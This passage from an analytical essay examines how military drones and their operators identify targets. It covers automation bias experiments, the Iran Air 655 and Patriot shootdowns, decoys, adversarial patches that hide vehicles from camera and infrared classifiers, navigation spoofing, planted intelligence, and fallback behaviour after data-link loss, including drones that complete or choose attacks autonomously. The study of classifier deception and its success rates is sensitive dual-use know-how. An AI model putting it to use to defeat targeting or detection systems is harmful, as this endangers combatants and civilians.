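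Horowitz and Kahn read this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but they randomised whether the advice was right, so a switch could correct a mistake or create one.

Kahn and colleagues separated the two by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated respondents aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. On the easier images, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets gave up a correct answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the source of the advice was well tested, but this made little difference to the civilians. These results support displaying uncertainty, at least to people trained to use it.

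Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, and the public had a great deal of exposure to AI in those years. The civilians had also identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, little better than guessing, so it was fairly sensible for them to take advice from a supposedly trained system.

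The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably reflects how the study defines rejection. Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet who was already right and kept the answer seems to count as having rejected the advice. Taken literally, the figure would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations, because the AI's advice was correct in only about half of the trials.

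This is still the best recent evidence about soldiers, and Kahn and colleagues call it the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. The experiment covers only errors of commission, in still pictures, with no lives at stake. How often an operator would miss a child the software failed to mark is still unknown.

### Iran Air Flight 655

Human review can fail in ways other than automation bias. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was pursuing Iranian gunboats through the Strait of Hormuz. Its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack. They fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board.

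Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). According to *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), published by ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history, Fogarty concluded that the airliner had been transmitting on the civilian channel, not the military one as officials had believed. The correct information was available, but people misinterpreted it.

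Kahn and colleagues go further and write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. ADST's account supports a narrower claim. A correct civilian code is good evidence of an airliner, but someone still has to read and interpret it, and a crew fighting gunboats had a strong reason to expect an attack. The airliner also failed to answer several radio challenges, but this pointed to a fighter only if an airline pilot would have heard them and realised they were meant for the airliner.

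If everyone is expecting a launcher, the operator watching the vehicle beside the wood could make a similar mistake by overruling a classifier that labels it a lorry. The safer rule is therefore to let operators reject, without anyone's permission, a target the classifier has identified, even though a launcher may escape. Approving a target the classifier has rejected should require new evidence or a second look, because it could kill a lorry driver.

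### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 Iraq war, crews operating Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, accepted the system's incorrect target classifications. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register (2004) reported. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that one of the two aircraft had been mistaken for a ballistic missile. That aircraft must have been White's, since the Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile.

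The British inquiry traced the Tornado's misclassification to the criteria the Patriot computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, these criteria were very broad because they drew on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter, based on what Iraq was known to have.

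The battery crew had little information they could use to correct the computer. FlightGlobal (2004) reported a suspected power failure in the Tornado's identification equipment, so the aircraft gave no friendly reply, although the equipment had seemed to its aircrew to be working. The Defense Science Board found that this type of equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, so the lack of a reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The Board also described poor communication with other air defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

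Their training made the crew even less likely to challenge the computer. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the software. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules (Caplin, 2004). Those rules authorised an attack on anything classified as an anti-radiation missile, so once the computer had classified the aircraft as one, the crew had almost nothing left to decide.

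The crew had a real reason to act fast, because they might have died if they had stopped to think and the object had been an anti-radiation missile. But missiles were extremely rare compared with friendly aircraft. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the Board rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At those odds, an alert from a classifier with a likelihood ratio of 18, like the one in the earlier example, would still leave the odds at more than 200 to 1 against a missile. Patriot's real ratio was presumably far higher, but it would have had to exceed 4,000 to make a missile the more likely explanation. This is only a rough guide, since a flight path or a warning from another radar could change the odds a great deal. Even so, an operator in that war should have been suspicious of almost any alert that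 nothing else supported.

The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with changes to software, displays and training. Without those other changes, giving the operator an extra button to press would have achieved very little.

### Review procedures and their costs

One way to keep the operator's judgement separate from the classifier's is to record it before the classifier's answer appears. The operator looks at an unlabelled picture and enters "launcher", "lorry" or "can't tell". If the operator changes the answer after seeing the label, both answers are kept, and the commander can treat the first as evidence and the second as partly the classifier's. Horowitz and Kahn used this order throughout their experiment, so their results can't show how much better this order is than the usual one.

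This procedure is weaker if operators see only vehicles that the classifier has flagged, because receiving a picture then hints at the classifier's result. Mixing in unflagged vehicles would remove the hint, but adding one for every flagged vehicle would double the operators' work.

Skitka tested whether adding a second person reduces errors in an experiment with 144 students, in which half of the crews had one member and half had two. On average, crews followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions from an automated aid, and a second person made no significant difference. This may be partly because people often put in less effort when they share a task. The second student also had multiplication problems to do and saw the same messages from the aid as the first. A reviewer who works alone, without seeing the machine's label or the first reviewer's answer, might do much better. This would require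 a second trained operator for every decision, and some launchers will drive away while the two compare answers.

The same experiment tested cheaper measures. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't reduce errors of omission. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that organisations favour training and new procedures because they blame errors on "over-reliance", but that the errors have several other causes that these measures don't address.

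Supervisors can also measure directly how often an operator rejects false targets by adding some to the queue, such as pictures of known lorries labelled "launcher". If the operator rejects 40 of 50 such pictures, the true rejection rate is probably between about 66% and 90%. Seeding false targets may also improve vigilance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A more accurate classifier could therefore make operators less careful, and seeded errors would give them a reason to keep checking.

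Seeding targets is riskiest in live operations. The software must prevent anyone from firing on a seeded target, and operators may reject a real launcher if they suspect it is a test. Seeding is safer in training and in quiet periods, although operators may then be more alert on test days than on other days.

Requiring reasons is easier, but the evidence for it is weak. Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on airline-type crews in a flight simulation and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful pilots. The pilots also falsely remembered seeing cues. An operator who writes down reasons after approving an attack could make the same mistake and leave investigators a false record of having seen tubes. It would be better to have the operator mark the tubes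 on the picture before approving, though this also adds time and could become a routine in which every operator circles the same long shape.

Longer explanations from the software aren't an easy substitute. According to Kahn and colleagues, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that the most effective designs make users engage critically and verify outputs independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

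For a planned attack, the most promising combination is probably to have operators judge the target before they see the label, and to test them regularly with deliberately planted errors. Neither measure is much use to a Patriot crew facing what may be an incoming missile. There, most of the effort has to go into tighter target profiles and better information before the alert.

### When the machine is the better judge

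Some people conclude the opposite, that human review can make identification worse. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* accepts that full automation is often best for tasks that need no flexibility and where the system is unlikely to fail. Patriot's record against ballistic missiles fits this description fairly well. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and it thought heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design.

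Skitka's first experiment gives some numerical support for this view. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They did worse than the unaided students on the events the aid got wrong, but gained more on the rest. The aid's instructions were right for 88 of the 100 events. Students with the aid corrected between five and six of its 12 errors but responded incorrectly to about five of the events it had got right, so human review improved the result by less than one event in 100.

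The same thing can happen with launchers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier flags 100 vehicles, of which 95 are launchers and five are lorries. An operator rejects three of the lorries and, by mistake, five of the launchers. The classifier alone was right about 95 vehicles, but after the operator's review only 93 are identified correctly.

The operator has saved three lorries but let five launchers escape, which is well worth it if hitting a lorry does four times as much harm as destroying a launcher does good. The case for review is weakest when the operator rejects vehicles more or less at random, because launchers are then as likely to be spared as lorries.

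A force could test whether an operator's confirmation helps identify a vehicle by comparing how well the classifier alone, the operator alone and the two together identify the same vehicles. If the two together do no better than the classifier alone, the operator's confirmation shouldn't count as evidence of what the vehicle is. The operator may still be needed to decide whether to attack it, since even a classifier that recognises launchers perfectly won't detect a family in a nearby farmhouse unless someone designed it to.

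## How deception can defeat several channels at once

A joint test shows how often the classifier and the operator fail on vehicles the testers picked, but an enemy who wants them to fail will pick different ones. Suppose the test finds that both channels mistake the same lorry for a launcher in only one case out of 200. That rate holds as long as such lorries turn up by chance. If the enemy works out what those lorries have in common, it can build 50 more, and both channels will then fail together more often than the test predicted.

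In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 vehicles were launchers, and a yes from all three channels gave a 98.8% belief that a vehicle was a launcher. Suppose the enemy adds 50 dummy launchers to the district, and each has an 80% chance of fooling the classifier, a 60% chance of fooling the operator and a 50% chance of fooling the intelligence source (these numbers are also invented). On average, 28 launchers, 12 dummies and a third of an ordinary vehicle now get three yeses, so the belief falls to 70%. Even ten dummies would lower it to 91%. Each channel would still pass its old test, and testing them on another thousand ordinary lorries would only make the commander more confident in the wrong figure.

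Against an opponent, it is therefore more useful to ask how hard it would be to make the channels err together. That depends on the kind of deception, because each kind affects different channels.

### Decoys and camouflage

US military doctrine, as quoted in Finabel (2025), defines a decoy as an imitation meant to "deceive enemy surveillance devices or mislead enemy evaluation". This covers both machines and people, and a good dummy launcher can fool all three channels: the classifier, the operator who watches the same pictures, and the reconnaissance flight behind an intelligence report. Camouflage can fool the same channels by making a real launcher look like the trees behind it or an ordinary lorry.

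Both sides in Ukraine use decoy tanks. Euromaidan Press (2025), relaying a report in Forbes, describes decoys ranging from wooden frames under canvas to inflatables that also mimic a tank's heat and radar signatures. Cheap ones may be good enough. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues for medium-quality decoys over perfect ones, even against weapons that recognise targets automatically, partly because an opponent with limited processing power, who also has to fight for the use of radio and satellites, can't examine every object closely.

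On 26 January 2026, a Russian loitering munition hit a full-scale model of an F-16 fighter at a Ukrainian airfield. SOFX (2026) reports that independent analysts and the Russian unit both confirmed it was a decoy. Trench Art's *There Are A Bunch Of Fake F-16s Sitting Around In Ukraine* (2026) points to the aircraft's appearance in the munition's own video. If the video did give the model away, the evidence had reached the Russian side before the impact, and either nobody recognised it in time or someone thought the attack was worth making anyway.

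A launcher is a military objective because it can fire rockets, but a classifier measures its outline and heat, so a decoy has to copy only those features to fool it. Sari calls these learned features proxies for the legally relevant ones, and contrasts them with the radar emissions that the Harpy hunts, which define its targets. Emissions may also become unreliable, since United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that engineers are exploring decoys that send out false radio or radar signals.

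The best way to expose a dummy is to check what it does over time. A real launcher arrives under its own power, leaves tracks, has a crew who eat and sleep nearby, and usually moves soon after firing. An operator with several hours of video or an analyst with yesterday's satellite pictures may notice that none of this has happened, but a classifier that works from single images can't.

### Inputs crafted to fool a classifier

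An adversarial input is an object or pattern designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. It works against the classifier on every aircraft that runs the same software, and often against similar software too. It doesn't have to fool a person, so an operator who looks at the image can catch it. But if the pattern hides a launcher, the software draws no box around the launcher on the screen, and people who rely on an aid tend to miss what it doesn't mark.

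*Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (Radionavigation Laboratory, July 2026) reported that Russian military trucks had appeared in stripes meant to confuse machine vision. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory explains that a classifier's training data is unlikely to include zebra-striped trucks, so the software may not recognise one. The report gives no figures for how often this works. A human pilot would probably spot a striped truck more easily than a green one, so the stripes become much more useful if the drone has lost contact with its operator.

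### False navigation signals and messages

A false satellite-navigation signal does not change the pictures but makes the aircraft calculate the wrong position. Like the misdrawn map described earlier, it can tie a sound report to the wrong vehicle, so this deception disrupts the connection between channels.

Inertial sensors can expose a false satellite signal because they measure the aircraft's own acceleration and rotation, which gives an estimate of its position without any outside signal. But this estimate drifts, so a small disagreement with satellite navigation is hard to interpret. Landmarks in the camera's view provide another check. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, leaves out drones partly because many drones depend heavily on satellite navigation and inertial sensors. That dependence would make a false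 signal more serious for a drone than for a car that also has lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

False messages threaten everything that arrives over the data link, which can include the operator's confirmation and new intelligence, so one forged sender could supply two of the three yeses. Khan and colleagues list fabricated data from other vehicles among the known attacks on cars, and drones that share sightings have the same weakness. Cryptographic authentication can show that a message didn't come from the operator, but it doesn't protect against a genuine operator or friendly drone passing on false information in good faith.

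### Planted intelligence

A false report in the intelligence channel can spread to other channels, because planners use it to choose the search area and the operator hears about it at the briefing.

The report can mislead the analyst without mentioning the vehicle beside the wood. Suppose that one such vehicle in 200 is a launcher, but a few planted rumours persuade the analyst that the figure is one in 20. After the classifier and the operator both identify the vehicle as a launcher, the correct probability that it is one is 45%. The analyst calculates 89.5%, which is above the 80% threshold from the earlier example. Both channels that observed the vehicle worked as usual, and the rumours changed only the analyst's initial estimate.

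The law expects attackers to allow for such deception. Sari cites an expert manual on air and missile warfare that requires them to verify targets using sources that are up to date and reliable by the standards of sound military practice, allowing for possible enemy disinformation. NATO's targeting process also has a quality-control stage that tests the intelligence behind a target before anyone approves it. A commander who is deceived despite proper checks may not have broken the rule, but one who never considered the possibility of deception probably has.

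The duty means that an informant's false alarm rate has to include lies as well as honest mistakes. The informant's record is a poor guide to whether they are lying, because someone who has passed on ten accurate but minor reports may be reliable, or may have been building up trust for a false eleventh. Having someone take a fresh look at the vehicle, preferably someone who hasn't heard the report, can expose a lie. Asking who would gain from the attack can also help.

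### Does it help to use different kinds of sensor?

The usual answer to deception is to add sensors that work on different physical principles. An ordinary camera records reflected light, an infrared camera records heat, lidar measures shape and distance, and radar measures how an object reflects radio waves. Paint that makes a launcher look like forest to an ordinary camera may not hide its engine's heat from an infrared camera. A disguise that fools all four sensors must meet four sets of requirements, so fewer designs should work, and those that do should be more expensive.

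Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that this argument assumes nobody can attack all the sensors at the same time. They then designed and 3D-printed an object to defeat a self-driving car's camera and lidar together, and tested it with real devices. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), the object evaded every combined detector they tried. The survey also describes work from 2022 in which false lidar signals defeated all eight algorithms tested, including ones that combined lidar with a camera, and a 2024 study that used a single object against camera, lidar and radar. These results refute the strongest version of the argument, that deceiving several sensors at once is practically impossible.

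More recent work gives a better idea of how often such deceptions succeed. In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, tried to hide vehicles from the paired ordinary and infrared cameras that many drones carry. In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tried the same across a wider range of temperatures and landscapes. Khan and colleagues included their own simulation in their review. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed a self-driving car's camera and radar one at a time.

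| Study | Sensors | Aim | Result | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Ordinary and infrared cameras | Hide a vehicle | 57.5–74.6% success | Digital; also real drone flights, reported mostly through example pictures |
| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary and infrared cameras | Hide a vehicle | 64.1–86.1% on existing images; 56.5% on average across simulated landscapes | Digital |
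| Khan and colleagues | Several, including lidar | Create an object that isn't there | Phantom objects detected with high confidence | Digital |
| Zhou and colleagues | Camera and radar | Make detection worse | Detection score down by up to a quarter with the camera disturbed, and by up to 8% with the radar disturbed | Digital |

The patterns' success depended partly on knowing the classifier. Against software it was not designed for, Long and colleagues' pattern hid 45% to 57% of the vehicles, and Huang and colleagues' hid 36% to 63%. An enemy that has never had access to the aircraft's classifier might therefore still hide about half of its launchers in any one image. A drone takes many images in a long pass, and recognizing the vehicle in one of them could be enough to find it. But the pattern stays on the roof in every image, so the chances of recognizing the vehicle are far from independent.

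The digital tests probably overstate how well the deception would work in the field. Huang and colleagues' success rate dropped when the landscape varied, even in simulation. In the flights by Long and colleagues, the pattern worked at roughly 10 to 100 metres, a range that matters more for a small attack drone on its final approach than for an aircraft searching a district from high up. Khan and colleagues found little real-world testing in the studies they reviewed, most of which attacked only one sensor.

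Zhou and colleagues' results are less reassuring about radar than they look. In such detection software, the camera's data commonly determine where there might be an object, and the software keeps only the radar readings that match one of those places. False radar readings do little harm because the software discards most of them. But radar also can't reveal a vehicle that the camera has missed, so the two sensors provide something close to a single channel.

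The damage from a disturbed camera may also be worse than the table suggests. Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images, and the scores levelled off at almost the same value under quite different disturbances. One explanation is that the software was by then detecting almost nothing in front of the car, while its other cameras kept the average up.

Designers can avoid some of this by having each sensor produce its own answer and comparing the answers before combining them. If the radar indicates a large metal object where the camera shows only bushes, the mismatch is a reason to look again. Zhou and colleagues recommend checks of this kind. They work well against a deception that reaches one sensor, but if an object produces the same false answer from every sensor, comparing the answers won't reveal it.

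Russia's decoy drones come close to defeating several channels at once. Russia launches them in swarms with armed Shahed attack drones, and according to the Ukrainian outlet Espreso, the decoys copy the armed drones' radar, visual and thermal signatures. In ABC News' *Operation False Target*, Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian air force, calls each one "just a point on the radar" and says the force can't tell exactly what it is during flight. The important difference between the two is the warhead, which none of these sensors measures. A fourth sensor would help only if it could detect a difference between an armed drone and a cheap decoy with a small engine.

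The argument for different sensors is therefore weaker, but it still holds because they make deception more expensive. The commander needs to compare that expense with the cost of being deceived. If a canvas decoy launcher with a heater inside costs less than the missile that destroys it, the enemy can afford to keep building decoys.

The experiments in the table involved hiding real objects or creating imaginary ones. None involved making a civilian lorry look like a rocket launcher to two different sensors, the deception most likely to kill the driver.

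### Deceiving a veto and deceiving a majority

The rule for combining channels affects which deception an enemy will choose. Under a veto rule, the enemy gains most by making a launcher look protected. Majority voting makes it easier to pass off a protected object as a target, because the enemy does not have to deceive every channel. An enemy might want a protected object to be attacked so it can blame the attacker for the deaths.

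Suppose the enemy has a 60% chance of deceiving the classifier, a 20% chance of deceiving the operator and a 30% chance of deceiving the intelligence source, and that these chances are independent. If any one of the three can veto an attack, the enemy has a 78% chance of shielding a launcher, because it only has to deceive one of them. To get a majority for attacking a lorry, the enemy has to deceive at least two, and it has a 29% chance of doing so. A single disguise that works on both the classifier and the operator would bring the second figure much closer to the first.

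A force can use both rules together, attacking only if a majority of channels indicate a launcher and none reports a protected object. To provoke an attack on a real ambulance, the enemy would have to make two channels identify it as a launcher and keep every channel from reporting its red cross. This makes the deadlier deception harder, but the enemy can still shield a launcher as easily as before by painting a cross on it. If the veto only pauses the attack, that shield lasts until someone has checked the cross. Varying the angle, timing and sensor makes the check harder for the enemy to prepare for.

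Additional Protocol I allows camouflage, decoys and misinformation as ruses of war, but forbids improper use of the red cross. In the earlier example, the operator reported a red cross, the other two channels indicated a launcher, and the vehicle was equally likely to be an ambulance or a launcher. If the enemy paints crosses on just one launcher in 100, the chance that the vehicle is a launcher rises to 90%. A commander who relied on the calculation alone would start attacking vehicles with red crosses, and about one in 11 of the vehicles attacked would be an ambulance.

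## What is lost with the link, and what the system should do next

A commander who pauses an attack to check a painted red cross needs the data link to get another look at the vehicle and then to tell the aircraft what to do. If the link fails, the operator can't confirm again that the vehicle beside the wood is a launcher, and can't call off an attack that has already begun. Losing the ability to call off the attack is easier to forget, because it matters only when something changes.

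### How a link fails

Since pictures and commands can fail separately, what the operator can still do depends on which part of the link has failed:

| What has failed | Can the operator see a new danger? | Can the operator stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | No | No |
| Pictures from the aircraft | No | Yes, but without knowing when to |
| Commands to the aircraft | Yes | No |
| The link comes and goes | Sometimes | Only if an order gets through in time |
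| The link is slow | Yes, but late | Yes, but late |

Total loss is the simplest case to plan for, since it soon becomes obvious at both ends. One-way loss is harder to detect from the aircraft. An operator may send no orders for several minutes because none are needed, so silence on the command channel doesn't prove that it has failed. Designers usually solve this with a regular signal from the ground station. If the signal stops for a set time, the aircraft treats the link as lost and begins the fallback behaviour that people chose for it in advance.

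An intermittent link can defeat that arrangement. If the timer is set to 30 seconds and a signal gets through every 20, it never runs out. The aircraft carries on as if supervised, while the operator sees perhaps three frozen pictures a minute. A better timer would reset only when the operator receives a picture good enough to identify the vehicle.

With a slow link, pictures and orders go out of date before they arrive. A lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is about 40 metres ahead of where it appears in pictures that arrive three seconds late. Late approvals are worse, because if an operator approves an attack at 12:00 and the order arrives at 12:04, the approval was for the scene as it was four minutes earlier. Approvals should therefore expire, but an order to stop should remain valid however late it arrives.

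### Accident or jamming

Links often fail by accident, such as when a hill blocks the signal, an aerial breaks, or someone at the ground station trips over a cable. These accidents have nothing to do with what the aircraft is looking at, whereas an enemy who jams a link chooses where to do it and often when.

Jamming is weak evidence that there is something nearby worth protecting. Suppose that 90% of the launchers in a district are under jamming, and 60% of the other vehicles. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the probability that a vehicle is a launcher from 5% to only about 7%. Even this increase may count the same fact twice if the 5% already reflects how close the district is to the front. Jamming also covers an area, so every lorry there loses radio contact along with the launcher, and the jammer may belong to the attacker's own side.

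An enemy that can jam the data link may also be sending false satellite-navigation signals, so losing the link is another reason to doubt the aircraft's reported position. Iran claimed to have used both methods to capture an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, although US officials blamed the loss on a malfunction.

Onboard software often can't tell whether a link failed by accident or because of an attack, so planners have to choose a fallback behaviour that is acceptable in both cases.

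### How a confirmation ages

Return to the moment when all three channels had given a yes and the belief that the vehicle was a launcher stood at 98.8%. The link now fails. The aircraft keeps tracking the vehicle, but in each minute there is some chance that the track moves to another one, perhaps under the trees or in traffic. Suppose the chance is 2% (an invented figure), and that one in 20 of the vehicles it might move to is a launcher. After *t* minutes, the belief that the aircraft is following a launcher is

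0.98<sup>*t*</sup> × 98.8% + (1 − 0.98<sup>*t*</sup>) × 5%

The first part covers the case where the track has stayed on the original vehicle, and the second the case where it has moved.

| Minutes since the last confirmation | Three yeses, 2% risk per minute | Classifier and operator only, 2% risk | Three yeses, 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 89.5% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 74% | 97% |
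| 30 | 56% | 51% | 93% |
| 60 | 33% | 30% | 88% |

The belief drops below the 80% threshold from the earlier example after about 11 minutes with all three yeses, and after about six with only two. The evidence is as good as it was, but the chance that it concerns the vehicle in view keeps falling.

The last column might describe a single vehicle on open ground, where there is little to confuse the tracking software. Assuming a constant risk is a simplification, because most tracks probably go wrong at particular moments. If the vehicle drives under trees and there is a one-in-five chance that a different one comes out, the belief falls to 80% at once, as far as it would fall in 11 minutes of ordinary tracking. An aircraft that measures only the time since the last confirmation would miss this drop.

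While the link works, the operator can look again and undo most of the ageing. Without it, the onboard classifier can still check the vehicle again, which helps even if it always gives the same answer about the same vehicle. A second yes would then add nothing about the original vehicle, but it would make a switch less likely, since most lorries would get a no. After 10 minutes, a fresh yes would raise the belief from 82% back to about 98%.

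However, tracking software is most likely to confuse vehicles that look alike. If the classifier raises a false alarm for 60% of the lorries that the track might have moved to, a new positive result raises the belief only to about 88%. After 30 minutes the corresponding figures are 95% and 68%. Onboard checks can therefore extend an earlier confirmation for a while, but they are least reliable when the track is most likely to have switched to another vehicle.

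### People who arrive after the confirmation

None of these percentages concerns the people near the vehicle, who may have arrived since the operator last looked.

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. When the link fails, anyone who could stop the attack is much less likely to learn of either problem. Attackers who know in advance that jamming is likely can foresee losing the means to cancel. They have to take this into account when they plan the attack, even though they could argue that they can't cancel it once they can't reach the weapon.

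The system should keep a separate estimate of whether people are near the target. Suppose the farmyard is empty when the link fails and there is a 1% chance per minute that someone arrives and stays. The chance that someone is there is 10% after 10 minutes and 26% after 30. Arrivals depend more on timetables than on an average rate, so an attack confirmed at 12:50 near a school that finishes at 13:00 would carry a far higher risk than either figure.

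Merging this estimate with the belief about the vehicle would hide the fact that the aircraft can recheck the vehicle but not the farmyard, because its classifier was built to recognise launchers. The military advantage can also disappear if another unit has already destroyed the launcher, and the wreck may still match the target profile.

### Five things an aircraft can do

Doing nothing isn't an option for an aircraft in the air, because it will keep flying somewhere until its fuel or battery runs out. Each of the common fallback behaviours relies on a different belief:

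| Fallback behaviour | What has to be true for it to work | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The aircraft can still find its position and a safe route | Collision, or an armed aircraft in the wrong place; the launcher escapes |
| Wait for contact | The link will come back before the fuel runs out | Losing the aircraft; acting on an old approval when contact returns |
| Abort and disarm | The warhead becomes safe, and the aircraft can come down where it harms nobody | A crash or an unexploded weapon; the launcher escapes |
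| Complete the attack on a preselected target | The identification was right, the track hasn't moved, and the surroundings haven't changed much | Killing the driver of another vehicle, or people who have just arrived |
| Search for a new target | The classifier alone can identify a target nobody has confirmed | A fresh chance of a mistake with each vehicle it examines |

None of the first three depends on identifying a particular vehicle as a launcher. They can still kill people, but mostly through accidents that any aircraft could have. They also work well in sequence. An aircraft could circle for a few minutes in case the link returns, then fly home, and disarm its weapon if it can't get there.

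An aircraft that completes an attack after losing its link relies on a human decision that is getting older, so the time left to reach the target matters a great deal. A small drone flying at 20 metres a second covers its last 500 metres in 25 seconds, and at a 2% risk per minute the belief drops only from 98.8% to about 98.1%. If the link fails that late, aborting can be more dangerous than continuing, since the drone has to come down somewhere and may still be armed. An aircraft that needs another half-hour would strike on a decision at least half an hour old, although both would be completing an attack on a preselected target.

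An aircraft that searches for a new target has no earlier confirmation to rely on. In the running example, a positive result from the classifier alone means a 48.6% probability that the target is a launcher, so about half of such attacks would hit something else. The next section considers whether better sensors could ever make these attacks justifiable.

A Russian drone may have chosen its own target in an attack on 6 July 2026. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* relays a New York Times investigation into the attack, which struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to the investigation, operators directed the drone to the station, and its software then chose what to hit there. The people who examined the wreckage, including Ukrainian commanders and forensic investigators, found an Nvidia computer and software that appeared to have visually picked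 out the target, probably some propane tanks. This is reasonable evidence of what the drone could do, but it doesn't establish whether the drone chose its target because it had lost its link or would have done so anyway. Much of the expertise also came from one side in the war.

### Target lock and Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine has made wide use of the fourth behaviour, completing an attack on a preselected target. With "target lock", an operator marks a target on the screen while the picture is still good. Software then follows that part of the image and steers the drone into the target, even if jamming cuts the link during the last few hundred metres. Small drones often lose contact at this stage because they drop behind trees and hills, and because armies put jammers close to what they want to protect.

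In 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 10–20% of drones successfully engage their targets without this automation and 70–80% do with it. Her work drew heavily on Ukrainian officials and developers, who know the technology best but also have reasons to promote it. A drone that keeps flying through jamming will hit something more often, but the success rate doesn't measure how often the lock slid from a military vehicle to the thing beside it. Outsiders have published very little about that error, which is the one that matters for identification.

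Operation Spiderweb drew the most attention to these methods. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and as many operators. The SBU said the drones hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters they estimated that up to 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed. Satellite pictures showed roughly a dozen wrecks.

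A few days later the SBU added that some drones had lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route to a designated target. This is plausible, because large bombers parked in the open are close to ideal targets for such a system. They stay still, and nothing else on an airfield looks much like them. But the evidence is almost entirely the SBU's own statement. The videos it released mostly came over working links, so they show what happened while an operator could see. The satellite pictures show burnt aircraft, but not who or what was steering the drones.

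Even if the claim is true, we can learn little from the result about the vehicle beside the wood. Ukrainian planners knew long before the attack what stood on those airfields, and they knew few civilians would be near the aircraft. Their confirmation could be hours old and still be good. None of this holds for a launcher that moves after firing in a district full of pipe lorries.

### The American rule on link loss

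In November 2012, the first version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons carried by unmanned platforms. Designers had to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", such a weapon would not select and engage a target unless an authorised operator had already selected it. A drone whose operator had chosen the vehicle beside the wood could therefore finish the attack after losing its link, but could not search for another launcher.

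Three senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside the link-loss rule, once before development and again before the forces received it. The Deputy Secretary could waive this review in an emergency. The rule also set no limit on how old the operator's selection could be. Another provision partly filled this gap by requiring weapons to complete an engagement within a period that matched the operator's intentions, or else stop or seek more human input.

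In 2017 the Department of Defense changed only titles and references in the directive, so the rule remained. It dropped the sentence when it rewrote the whole directive in January 2023.

Most of the deleted provision's effect survives. A semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, and it is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone that hunts for new targets once its link fails has such a mode, so senior officials would normally have to approve it twice. They could have approved the same drone under the 2012 text, so the deletion changed less than it appears to.

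The newer text drops a plain requirement that an engineer could test by cutting the link and seeing whether the weapon picked a target. The engineer now has to ask what the designers intended, which is harder to check on a test range.

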